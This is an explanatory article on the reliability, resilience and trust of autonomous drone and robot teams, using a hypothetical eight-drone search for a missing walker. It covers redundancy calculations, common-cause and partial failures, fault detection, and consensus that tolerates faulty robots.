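# Autonomous robot teams in open worlds: reliability, resilience and trust

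## What robot teams are asked to do, and why autonomy makes it harder

A robot team is two or more robots that share a task and affect one another's success. Such teams move goods in warehouses, and farmers, builders and rescue services use teams of drones. Engineers call a large team a swarm when its members coordinate mostly with their neighbours and take no orders from a central computer. Many teams now work in an open world, a setting where nobody can list every object, event and condition in advance. A warehouse is nearly closed because its owner knows where the shelves stand and decides who walks between them, but nobody has that knowledge or control on a mountain in bad weather.

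Rescue services already use drones heavily. The Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025, according to Huse's (2026) magazine feature *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* describes a search of the north face of Monviso, in the Alps, for a man missing since September 2024. In July 2025, drones took 2,600 photographs over 183 hectares in five hours. Software searched the photographs in an afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels that turned out to be the dead man's helmet.

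Searches by drones that steer themselves are at an earlier stage. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports three missions on Učka mountain in Croatia. In each, a single autonomous drone flew over ground where volunteers were hunting for hidden markers. The share of people detected was close to the search model's prediction. The paper proposes extending the work to several drones searching at once.

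### Eight drones and a missing walker

Suppose a walker is missing, and a rescue service sends eight drones to search 1.5 square kilometres of partly wooded hillside. One person supervises all eight. Each drone has a camera, software that detects human shapes, a radio link to the others and a battery that lasts 30 minutes.

This case is invented, but Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026) simulated very similar searches in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, and their figures indicate its scale. Their drones fly at 50 kilometres an hour and a height of 80 metres, from which the camera covers a square of ground 30 metres on a side. About 1,670 such squares cover the hillside, or about 210 per drone, and the team could fly over all of them in about eight minutes. Seeing the walker is harder than reaching the right square, because a drone above that square had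 roughly a 40% chance of detecting the person in the simulations. One complete sweep would therefore miss the walker more often than not. Further sweeps help if whatever hid the walker the first time does not do so again.

### What the terms mean on the hillside

*Reliability* is the probability that a robot or team does its task for a stated time under stated conditions. For the drones, it could be the probability that they cover the whole hillside within 30 minutes in dry weather and moderate wind. A system's *operating conditions* are the limits of weather, place, traffic and communication within which someone claims it is safe, and a reliability figure means little without them.

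*Robustness* is keeping performance under disturbances that the designers foresaw and bounded, without changing how the team is organised. For example, if they chose motors for gusts of up to 12 metres a second, the drones hold their lanes in those gusts. *Resilience* is keeping or regaining function after a disruption that nobody modelled, often by reorganising the team. If a rescue helicopter arrives unannounced and the drones have to clear the upper slope, a resilient team divides up the lower ground again and goes back up when the helicopter has left. A team can handle wind very well and still be unable to adapt to the helicopter. A team can also be resilient but unreliable, if its drones redistribute their lanes well whenever one drops out but this happens every few minutes.

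Trust comes in two kinds, and flying well does not guarantee either. *Calibrated trust* is human reliance that matches what the system can do in a given situation. If the detection software works well over pasture and badly under pines, a supervisor with calibrated trust accepts a report of "nothing here" from the pasture but sends people on foot to search under the pines. *Inter-robot trust* is the weight that one robot gives to information from another. If drone three has a fogged lens and reports its strip clear, and the other seven drones give that report full weight, none of them goes back to look, even though all eight are flying perfectly.

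*Assurance* means giving other people good grounds for believing claims of this sort. It can include *runtime assurance* during flight, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to break a safety limit, such as the minimum distance between two drones. It also includes a written *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Even if the eight drones were safe, an authority would have good reason to keep them away from a village if nobody could show that they were.

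### Robustness against resilience

*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of multi-robot research, uses structure to distinguish robustness from resilience, two words people often use interchangeably. A robust team withstands a disturbance without changing its organisation, while a resilient team transforms itself to meet unmodelled conditions. Resilience also aims to keep the work going at all rather than to keep it efficient, so it counts as a success if five remaining drones finish the hillside slowly.

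The survey also draws on the control theorist John Doyle and his collaborators, who argue that any attempt to maximise robustness creates fragility somewhere else. In their simplest example, a feedback controller that reduces error in one range of frequencies increases it in another. On a larger scale, the best-designed networks survive random component failures but remain very fragile to kinds of targeted attack that their designers left out of the model.

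The designers of the hillside team might guard against radio dropouts by stationing two of the eight drones high above the slope as relays, each able to take over from the other. Ordinary dropouts would no longer matter, but the other six drones would depend on the relays, and ice forming at the relays' height would bring down both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or defect disables several robots together, so redundancy does not help.

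Prorok and colleagues also state their distinction mathematically. Let *f* be the team's performance, *x* its decisions and φ the description of the disturbance.

- A pre-operative method fixes φ before take-off and picks the best decisions given it: max over *x* of *f*(*x* | φ).
- An intra-operative method revises the description and the decisions together in flight: max over *x* and φ of *f*(*x*, φ).
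- A post-operative method searches the records of past missions for the φ that gives the best performance on them.

From this they conclude that no pre-operative method can address a disturbance outside the robots' model. This is nearly true by definition, since an event inside the model would have been foreseen. It also understates the value of spare capacity, because two extra drones would help against many events that nobody modelled. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (Alexis, 2020) counts such spares directly, since it defines resilience as robustness, redundancy and resourcefulness together. The stricter usage has one practical advantage, which is that a builder cannot claim resilience just by buying more of the same drone. However, Prorok and colleagues list the measurement of resilience as an open problem, whereas reliability can in principle be estimated by counting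 failures.

### Preprogrammed, centrally coordinated and decentralised teams

Teams differ in where the decisions happen. In a *preprogrammed* team, a person fixes every route before take-off. The eight drones fly parallel lanes, and if one of them spots the walker, nothing in the plan makes the others respond. Drone light shows work this way, and they have also had accidents.

In a *centrally coordinated* team, one computer gathers the information and assigns the tasks. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025) presents a ground station that merges the views of several cheap drones into one three-dimensional map. A single operator uses the map to direct all the drones where satellite positioning does not work. *UAVGENT* (2026) uses a language model as the coordinator. An officer gives instructions in words, the model assigns each drone a point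 in the forest, and a drone that arrives without having seen anybody reports "clear". When one drone detects the missing person, the model sends all of them to form a ring around the spot. UAVGENT is a hybrid, because it distributes flight control among the drones. Central coordination gives the supervisor one coherent picture, but the search stops if the central computer fails.

In a *decentralised* team, each robot decides for itself, using what it senses and the messages it receives. In the decentralised simulation by Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame, every drone carries its own copy of a map that shows the probability that the walker is in each square. The map is built from five models of how lost people behave, such as how far they stray from a path and whether they go up or down. To choose where to fly, a drone draws a random value for each nearby square from its current belief and favours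 the routes with the highest draws. This technique, called Thompson sampling, sends drones mostly to promising squares and sometimes to uncertain ones. A penalty for flying within 300 metres of a teammate keeps the drones spread out. After each leg, they exchange observations and update their maps.

In simulation, teams of 5 to 20 drones found the lost person in about 87% of runs over 1.5 square kilometres, and in about 75 to 91% over 3.8 square kilometres. The paper argues for decentralised control because real rescues have poor communications and single points of failure, but its simulated drones never lose contact with one another. The results therefore show that the search method works, but they do not test its main claimed advantage, which is coping with poor communications.

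### What changes as autonomy grows

When eight pilots fly one drone each, a pilot who sees a drone drifting corrects it or brings it down, often without knowing the cause. Without the pilots, onboard software has to handle the fault, and it can respond only to what it detects. Alexis stresses that this takes knowledge of the robot's internal health. He adds the harder requirement that a robot should recognise when it cannot deal with a situation at all, and change or suspend its mission. The usual fallback is a *failsafe*, a preset action such as hovering, returning or landing when the drone detects a fault. A failsafe that suits one drone may not suit a team. A drone that flies straight home crosses its neighbours' lanes, and eight drones that lose the same satellite signal may all start to descend at once.

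More autonomy also moves judgement into learned components, which developers train on examples instead of writing out rules. No one can fully specify what a person looks like from 80 metres up, in every posture, coat and kind of undergrowth, so testers have no complete standard to check the software against. An *out-of-distribution input*, a situation unlike the training data, may produce a confident wrong answer. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Manzini and Murphy on detectors that matched the state of the art on benchmark images but, in real conditions, mistook rocks and tree limbs for people and overlooked victims. Barr's group saw similar errors in simulated searches and required the human operator to approve every suspected find.

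Commands in ordinary language add another gap. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys drones that follow such commands and lists ambiguous wording among the main obstacles to real use, along with outdoor perception and the difference between simulation and reality. For example, the order "Search along the upper path" becomes ambiguous if the drone finds two upper paths on the hillside.

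Communication then lets one robot's errors spread to the others. In the method of Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame, each observation enters the shared belief with the weight 1 − λσ², where σ² is the fraction of ground that trees hide and λ is 0.665. An observation of open grass gets full weight, and one of closed canopy gets about a third. The formula has no term for the sender, so observations from drone three, with its fogged lens over open pasture, would get the same weight as those from a drone with a clear lens.

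The damage from losing a robot depends on how the team works together. Prorok and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which robots mostly keep out of one another's way, from cooperation, in which the benefit may appear only once enough robots take part. When eight drones each cover a parallel lane, losing one reduces coverage by an eighth. In a chain of radio relays, a single loss can cut off contact with every drone beyond the ridge.

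Meanwhile, the supervisor sees less of each machine. A supervisor who does nothing else for half an hour has under four minutes for each of eight drones. Barr and colleagues cite research in which operators with extensive control tasks worked effectively with two drones, while even experienced ones struggled with three or more in complex settings. Their own system therefore relies on alerts. A drone stops and waits for the operator when its detector is highly confident. When its detector is less confident, it scans further and sends an alert that expires. In a preliminary trial, operators felt pressed to answer the many drone alerts and often missed messages from the advisory software.

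The fogged lens illustrates all of these changes. A pilot watching the picture would probably notice the fog. In the autonomous team, no sensor registers it, the detector finds nobody, the other drones treat the strip as clear, and the supervisor receives no alert because nothing was detected.

### What a clean record can support

Now let the rescue service fly 300 practice searches without a single failure. If each search fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean searches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

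(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons with no complications to report, for *n* above 30. For the drones the bound is 3/300, so the record supports a failure rate below about 1% and nothing stronger. A team that failed in one search out of a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 searches successfully. To support a rate below one in 10,000, the service would have to fly 30,000 searches without a failure.

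Even this modest claim requires the trials to be independent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* states this assumption at the start of the same calculation for patients. Eight drones flying together in 300 searches do not provide 2,400 independent trials, because all eight share the same wind, software and hill. The simulation by Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame has a milder form of this problem, because its 30 trials per configuration are ten runs of each of three real missing-person cases.

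The trials must also match the conditions the team will work in. If 270 of the 300 searches took place in calm air and 30 in gusts, the bound for gusty days is 3/30, or 10%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often each class should occur in service. This corrects for an unbalanced sample, but in an open world the list of classes is incomplete.

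Other evidence can strengthen the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), on self-driving cars, combines road-test results with the confidence gained beforehand from careful development and verification. How much this helps depends on how well justified that earlier confidence is.

### Kinds of evidence

Since clean runs alone support so little, engineers and regulators put together evidence of several kinds, each of which answers a different question.

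| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical models | If the assumptions about each robot hold, what follows for the team? |
| Proofs applied at run time | Can the controller break a given safety limit while its model of the robot is right? |
| Simulation and laboratory tests | How does the team behave in situations that testers can set up and repeat? |
| Experiments with people | Do supervisors notice trouble, and do they rely on the robots when they should? |
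| Field trials and competitions | Does the system work outdoors, at the sites and on the days tried? |
| Service records | How often do failures occur in routine use? |
| Accident investigations | How did one particular failure come about? |
| Safety arguments | Does the evidence as a whole justify this use under these operating conditions? |

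## What redundancy buys a team, and when it fails

A team with more robots than its task needs can lose some of them and still finish. Reliability engineers use the *k-out-of-N* model to calculate how much the spares raise the team's chance of finishing. In this model, a team of *N* robots succeeds whenever at least *k* of them work.

In the search for the missing walker, there are eight drones, so *N* is eight. Suppose the rescue service wants them to sweep the hillside at least two and a half times before their batteries run out after 30 minutes. Eight drones need about eight minutes per sweep. Leaving aside the flight out and back, six drones can make about 2.8 sweeps in that time and five can make about 2.3, so *k* is six.

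If each drone completes its mission with probability *r*, and the drones fail independently of one another, the team's probability of success is

*R* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *r*ⁱ × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *N*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* drones out of *N*. With *r* = 0.95, three outcomes count as success:

- All eight drones work: 0.95⁸ = 66.34%.
- Exactly seven work: 8 × 0.95⁷ × 0.05 = 27.93%.
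- Exactly six work: 28 × 0.95⁶ × 0.05² = 5.15%.

The team succeeds in about 99.4% of missions and fails in about one out of 170, while a single drone fails in one out of 20.

### One cause, eight losses

That figure depends heavily on failures being independent. In *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a short NASA guide, Adams says the formula requires independent trials and warns that it does not address common-cause failure.

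Suppose, then, that in 2% of missions a single event disables all eight drones. The team now succeeds only if the event does not happen and at least six drones work, which gives 0.98 × 0.994, or about 97.4%. The failure rate has risen from 0.6% to 2.6%, and the shared event accounts for more than three quarters of it. Extra drones barely help:

| Drones sent (six needed) | Success if failures are independent | Success with a 2% shared event |
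|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| 7 | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| 9 | 99.94% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.0% |

No number of spares can lift the last column above 98%.

The shared event can be much rarer than this and still matter. Suppose each drone fails in 5% of missions, and only a tenth of those failures come from an event that disables the whole team. That event happens in 0.5% of missions, yet it causes just over half of the team's failures, because independent faults defeat the team only when three of them coincide.

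The eight drones on the hillside share several possible causes of failure. They all run the same software, so a flaw that an odd terrain map triggers in one will probably appear in the others too. They take their positions from the same satellites, so one jammer can affect them all, as in some accidents at drone shows. They also share a radio band and fly in the same wind. A second positioning method, or software from a different supplier on half of the drones, would remove some of these shared causes, but neither would help against the wind.

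Weather can make drone failures correlated even if it never disables the whole team. Suppose a drone completes its mission with probability 0.97 on nine days out of ten and 0.77 on the windy tenth day. The average is still 0.95. The team succeeds in 99.9% of calm missions but only 73% of windy ones, or 97.2% overall. An engineer who used only the average and assumed independent failures would calculate 99.4%.

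### Where the threshold comes from

In Prorok and colleagues' terms, the hillside search is mostly *coordination*, so losing a drone reduces coverage only by that drone's share. Five drones would still sweep the slope twice, but the rescue service chose to count that as a failure. In *cooperation*, such as a chain of radio relays, the task itself determines the threshold for failure.

Prorok and colleagues add a third type, *collaboration*, in which the robots have different abilities and the team needs all of them. Their example is a forest search in which aircraft map large areas and ground vehicles look closely or retrieve what the team finds. Performance is then a step function, satisfactory only when all the abilities are present.

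Suppose the search takes place at night and only one of the eight drones carries a thermal camera. The mission then succeeds only if that drone and at least five of the other seven work, which happens in 94.6% of missions. This makes the team of eight slightly less reliable than a single drone. Putting a thermal camera on a second drone raises the figure back to 99.2%.

### Half-broken robots

These calculations assume that a robot either works or stops. Real robots can also fail partially, which can be worse for the team than stopping completely.

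Winfield and Nembrini, in *Safety in Numbers*, noted that researchers often called swarms robust but much less often backed the claim with analysis. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the claim with ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots. The robots had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon, but each could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it, not which direction it came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade behind them, and this difference made the whole group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. At least five robots had to cooperate to produce the drift.

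Bjerknes and Winfield first treated the group as a 5-out-of-10 system. They set each robot's chance of still working at time *t* to e^(−*t*/*M*), with a mean time before failure, *M*, of eight hours. This gives the group a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300.

Next they disabled robots on purpose and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times.

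| Robots disabled | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same spot unhindered) | 328 s |
| One, completely dead | 387 s |
| Two, completely dead | 453 s |
| One, with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two, with only their motors dead | 1,279 s (the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs) |

A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle to the others, but one that cannot move and still sends out infrared signals keeps attracting its neighbours, which holds the group in place. In some runs, healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

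This has a surprising effect on large swarms. In earlier work Bjerknes had found that a swarm's speed falls with the square root of its size (*v* = *C*/√*N*), while its diameter grows with the square root (*d* = *D*√*N*). On average the swarm must travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind. The time this takes is

*t* = *d*/(2*v*) = (*D*/2*C*) × *N*,

so it grows in direct proportion to the number of robots. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots works out at 87.9 seconds per robot.

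Bjerknes and Winfield then assumed that a swarm could free itself as long as no more than a tenth of its robots had failed, and put that threshold and the escape time into the k-out-of-N formula. A swarm of 20 needs about 29 minutes to free itself. On average, 1.2 more robots fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate two failures, so its reliability is about 0.9. A swarm of 40 needs 59 minutes, during which an average of 4.6 more robots fail. It can tolerate four, and its reliability is 0.5. If the robots lasted 24 hours on average instead of eight, the swarm could grow to about 70 before its reliability fell to 0.9.

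The figure of 40 is not a general limit, because the tolerance of one tenth comes from trials with ten robots and every breakdown in the model is of the worst kind. Bjerknes and Winfield rightly reply that one counterexample is enough to refute the belief that swarms are robust by default. Their mechanism also operates only when failures multiply faster than the swarm can get clear of them, which will not happen in every task.

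A drone with dead motors falls and does not hold the other drones in place. Drone three, with its fogged lens, is more like the half-broken e-puck, because it occupies a lane that no other drone will search. Millard (2016) also treats partial failure as a problem that adding robots cannot solve, and developed a method for robots to detect faults in one another.

### Noticing a failed teammate

The 99.4% for the hillside also depends on the other drones taking over a lost drone's lane, which they can do only after they detect the loss.

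The simplest method is a *heartbeat*, a short message that each robot sends at regular intervals. If a robot's heartbeats stop for long enough, its teammates treat it as lost. Choosing how long to wait is difficult. If the radio drops 30% of messages at random and each robot sends one heartbeat a second, three in a row will go missing by chance 2.7% of the time, and ten in a row about six times in a million. Waiting for ten avoids nearly all false alarms but takes seven seconds longer. Real interference comes in bursts, so the true false-alarm rate would be higher. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, built a visual version inspired by fireflies that flash in unison. Working robots could detect a failed one and physically remove it.

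A heartbeat shows only that a robot's radio and processor are running. Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, monitor how much of its task each robot has completed. A filter predicts the next progress reading, and a detector compares the size of the prediction error with that expected from a healthy robot. If the error stays too large for several steps in a row, the robot becomes "suspect", and then "faulty" if the error persists. Suspect robots get work only when no healthier robot can do it, and faulty ones get none. Requiring several bad readings in a row makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, the same trade-off as with heartbeats.

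In simulations with four robots and 0.1-second time steps, the detector caught an immobilised robot within about four steps, a slipping one after eight and one with a noisy sensor after eleven. Detecting lost communication took tens of steps, because the detector had no readings to judge. It also missed small faults. When Cline and colleagues halved the slip from 0.040 to 0.020 on their scale, detection accuracy fell from 96% to 12%. *Anticipating Degradation (2025)* argues that many faults develop gradually, and that dealing with them before they hindered the swarm worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost all the cases tested.

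Drone three would probably pass both tests. It sends its heartbeats, and a fogged lens does not change the distance travelled or area covered, which is how Cline and colleagues measure progress on coverage tasks. To expose the fault, another drone would have to search the same strip and get a different result. The team would then have to decide which result to believe, which is harder when robots may be sending false data.

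### Taking over the work

Once a team detects the loss of a robot, it can reassign that robot's work by auction. Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, simulated eight small drones searching a grid of 64 sectors. When a drone failed, the remaining drones bid for its sectors. Each bid rose with the drone's distance from the sector, and the lowest bid won.

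In 100 runs per condition, the team of eight drones found and confirmed its target in 99% of runs when no drones failed, 97% when one failed and 93% when two failed. The mean search time rose from 223 seconds to 307 and then 382. With two drones lost, the search took 71% longer, whereas six drones doing the work of eight should need only a third longer. Times varied so much between runs that the exact increase is uncertain. Reassignment took only 13 to 18 seconds on average. The unsuccessful runs happened because drones got stuck. Three neighbouring drones had to form a triangle around a suspected target and all agree on it, and this procedure had no time limit, so one blocked drone could stall the whole search.

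Reassigning a lost robot's work does not recover what that robot had learned. *Towards Resilient UAV Swarms* lists this loss of mission progress among the weaknesses of current methods. In a *SLEI3D (2026)* simulation, an exploring robot failed before passing on its group's inspection results, so another group had to start that inspection again. If the lost robot was the leader, the team must also replace it. The robots in *MATE-BT (2026)* have a fixed order of succession, and in simulation the next in line took over the mission when the leader failed.

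Recovery can be simple when robots work in parallel, even with real machines. *Learning from Fleet Experience (2026)* describes 96 robots collecting training data. When one robot lost the link to a motion sensor, the software discarded its unfinished attempt and restarted the robot in 11 minutes while the others kept working.

### When nobody announces the loss

In the auction study, a failing drone reports a bad battery, so the team knows at once, but a drone that hits a cliff sends no report. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, Horaira (2026) simulated this harder case with 34 drones that had to form a picture of 34 points, as in a light show. The drones had no central computer, and nothing told them how many were still flying.

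Each drone claims one point and renews its claim at every time step, and neighbours copy one another's claims by radio. A claim that its owner stops renewing fades according to

strength = *L* × 2^(−*a*/*h*),

where *L* is its strength at the last renewal, *a* is the number of steps since then and *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of about 18 steps, a full-strength claim falls below 5% after 79 steps, and another drone can then move in. Horaira proves that a dead drone's claim disappears from every surviving drone's table after about 7*h* steps at most, however many messages the radio loses, because only the owner can renew it.

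The points are ranked by importance, so the remaining drones can move from minor points to major ones and redraw the picture in less detail. Horaira let the picture form, deleted a random share of the drones, and counted a run as repaired if the remaining drones filled 90% of the most important points within 400 steps. Horaira ran each condition 80 times, with 10% of radio messages lost.

| Drones lost | Runs repaired | Median time to repair |
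|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 178 steps |
| 50% | 96% | 186 steps |
| 75% | 71% | 197 steps |

At ten steps a second, Horaira's illustrative rate, 186 steps take about 19 seconds. A central planner that received immediate notice of every loss needed 27 steps.

The fading claims were essential. After half the drones had gone, the survivors filled 96% of the important points with fading, but only 65% without it. The method's other ingredients, borrowed from models of ant colonies and bird flocks, mattered much less. A simpler method with the same fading claims and the same amount of tuning repaired the picture faster, and it succeeded in 88% of runs after a 75% loss. Horaira reports this openly, which makes the study more credible.

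A shorter half-life would speed up repair, but the team would more often treat working drones with poor radio links as dead. In a separate test of forming the picture, with very short radio range and 80% of messages lost, a version whose claims never faded succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 77% for Horaira's controller. A team working behind a ridge may therefore need a different half-life from one in an open valley.

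The simulated world was flat, with no wind or batteries, and each drone sensed nearby positions exactly. Horaira also changed one rule after seeing results on the first set of test runs. On a second set, the drones formed the picture 92% of the time in the hardest conditions, instead of 98%. A bigger gap between the study and the hillside search is that every lost drone in the study vanished completely. Drone three would keep renewing the claim to its lane, and the method would keep the other drones out of it. A 19-second delay matters little in a half-hour search, but the search can miss the walker if everyone wrongly believes a lane has been searched.

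### The missing failure rates

The 0.95 and the 2% in the hillside example are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 2%. The team succeeds 99.3% of the time if a shared event occurs in 0.1% of missions, but 94.5% of the time if it occurs in 5%. By the rule of three, supporting the 0.1% rate would take about 3,000 missions without such an event.

The nuclear industry has spent decades collecting the data that such estimates need. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on failure reports from American power plants over the most recent 15 years, and Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) published the resulting figures for the US nuclear regulator in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. Bjerknes and Winfield had far less data. They took their eight-hour figure from a study of 13 robots from three other manufacturers, and suspected that their own e-pucks failed more often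 because of the battery connector.

Giacomossi and colleagues and Horaira chose how many drones would fail in their simulations of recovery, so their results give the chance of recovering from a loss but don't supply the missing data on how often losses happen.

The k-out-of-N model can still help a rescue service choose between designs. If the shared event occurs in more than about 1% of missions, halving its probability helps the eight drones more than adding a ninth would. Below that rate, the ninth drone helps more. The service would need flight records to estimate how often the event occurs.

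## How robots can agree when some send false information

Spare drones can replace lost ones, but a drone that keeps flying and sends wrong data can disrupt the others' work. The cause may be a broken sensor, a software fault or an attacker who has taken control of the drone. Most of the theory treats these causes alike, so "bad robot" here means any robot that breaks the team's rules, by accident or on purpose.

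Decentralised teams often need a common value for some quantity. The eight drones on the hillside might need a single figure for the wind speed, because it determines how much battery each should keep for the flight home. *Consensus* is the process by which robots reach a common value by exchanging messages with their neighbours, meaning the robots within radio range. The usual method is repeated averaging. At each step, every robot replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those of its neighbours:

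*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where *x*ⱼ(*t*) is robot *j*'s value at step *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that robot *i* gives it. Each robot's weights add up to one. If all the drones follow this rule and messages can pass between any two of them, directly or through others, their values converge.

When robots reach agreement by averaging their values, one robot can bring the whole team to any value by repeating that value and never updating it, according to earlier proofs cited in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). Suppose seven drones measure a wind of 10 metres a second, while the eighth has a faulty instrument stuck at 100. If each of the seven replaces its value with the average of all eight at every step, they move to 21.25 after one step. Their distance from 100 shrinks by an eighth each time, so they reach 76 after ten steps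 and 94 after twenty.

### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a simple defence called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designers first choose *F*, the largest number of bad neighbours they expect any robot to have. At each step, every robot then does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the *F* largest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
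3. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it never discards.

Take a drone that holds 10 and hears 9, 11, 12 and 100 from its neighbours. The result depends on *F*:

| Rule | Values averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9, 10, 11, 12, 100 | 28.4 |
| W-MSR, *F* = 1 | 10, 11, 12 | 11 |
| W-MSR, *F* = 2 | 10, 11 | 10.5 |
| W-MSR, *F* = 3 | 10 | 10 |

Plain averaging gives a wind estimate more than twice as strong as the gusts the drones' motors can handle, which might send the whole team home. With *F* = 1, the drone updates its estimate to a sensible 11, but it also discards a 9 from an honest neighbour because it can't tell which neighbour is wrong.

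As long as no robot has more than *F* bad neighbours, the honest robots' values stay within the range they started in. If an honest robot keeps a false value higher than its own, it must have discarded *F* other values at least as high. Those *F* values and the one it kept cannot all be false, so some honest robot holds a value at least as high as the false one. The same argument works for low values, and it holds for any radio network.

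LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 robots with one bad member and noted that the bad robot could still steer the others to any value within the honest range by starting at that value and staying there. They argue that this is acceptable when honest measurements are close together, as they would be for wind speed.

It is much less acceptable for the search. Suppose one drone has glimpsed the walker and estimates a 0.9 probability that he is in a certain square, while the other seven estimate 0.05. With *F* = 1 and every drone in contact, the seven discard the 0.9 every time. The estimate of the drone that saw him falls to 0.17 after one step and 0.07 after two. W-MSR treats a true report that only one robot can make exactly as it treats a false one, so a team should send a sighting to the supervisor or have a second drone check it, and never average it with the other estimates.

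### Which networks allow agreement

Robots can stay in a safe range and still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots that fits the hillside well. A ridge divides the drones into two groups of four. Each drone hears everyone in its own group and two drones from the other. The western group measures a wind of 10, the eastern group measures 14, and the designers have set *F* to 2. Every drone then discards the two values from across the ridge, so the groups stay at 10 and 14 even though all eight drones are working perfectly.

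Engineers traditionally judge a network by its *connectivity*, the smallest number of robots whose loss would split the rest into separate parts. The ridge network does well by this measure, with a connectivity of five, but no drone receives information from enough drones on the other side. LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a stricter measure that captures this weakness. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of its robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least *r* neighbours outside its group. The ridge network is 2-robust but not 3-robust, because no drone has more than two neighbours across the ridge.

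LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR brings the honest robots to agreement if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no robot has more than *F* bad neighbours. Robustness guarantees that either the group of honest robots with the highest values or the group with the lowest contains a robot with at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most *F* of those neighbours are bad, so at least *F* + 1 are honest and have less extreme values. The robot discards at most *F* of these honest values, and the ones it keeps move its own value towards the middle. This repeats until the highest and lowest values meet.

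The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The rule works in some less robust networks, but never in one that is less than (*F* + 1)-robust, and for every *F* there is a 2*F*-robust network in which it fails. Older methods need only a connectivity of 2*F* + 1, but their robots must either know something about the network beyond their own neighbours or all be in direct contact with each other. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stronger condition as a trade-off for a method that is easy to compute.

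A team of eight drones that can all hear each other is 4-robust, the maximum for a network of eight. This is enough to pass the test for *F* = 1, which requires 3-robustness, but not the test for *F* = 2, which requires 5. The test is only a sufficient condition, so missing it does not show that the team would fail. LeBlanc and colleagues also give exact conditions for when the whole team contains at most *F* bad robots. Under those conditions, the fully connected team can tolerate two bad drones whatever they send, or three if each must send the same value to everybody.

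Bad drones can do more harm if they can send different values to different drones. Suppose three of the eight drones are bad and *F* is 3. Two of the five honest drones hold 10 and three hold 14. If the bad drones send each honest drone the value it already holds, the drones at 10 receive only three higher values and discard them all, and the drones at 14 receive only two lower values and discard both, so the two groups never agree. If the bad drones must all broadcast 10 to everyone, the drones at 14 receive five lower values, discard three and start to move. Radio broadcasts therefore give some protection that private messages do not, because every drone in range receives the same value.

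### The cost in links, and what movement does

Linking every pair of drones in a team of eight takes 28 links, but fewer are enough for *F* = 1. LeBlanc and colleagues show that an *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust when a new robot links to at least *r* of the existing ones. Five fully connected drones have ten links and are 3-robust. Adding three more drones, each linked to three already in the team, gives a team of eight with 19 links that is still 3-robust, which is enough for *F* = 1.

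To pass the (2*F* + 1) test, a team needs at least 4*F* + 1 robots, each with at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours. Guarding against two bad neighbours therefore needs at least nine robots, and guarding against three needs at least 13. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) look for networks that are as robust as possible with the fewest links. The 2025 paper tests its designs by simulating W-MSR on them.

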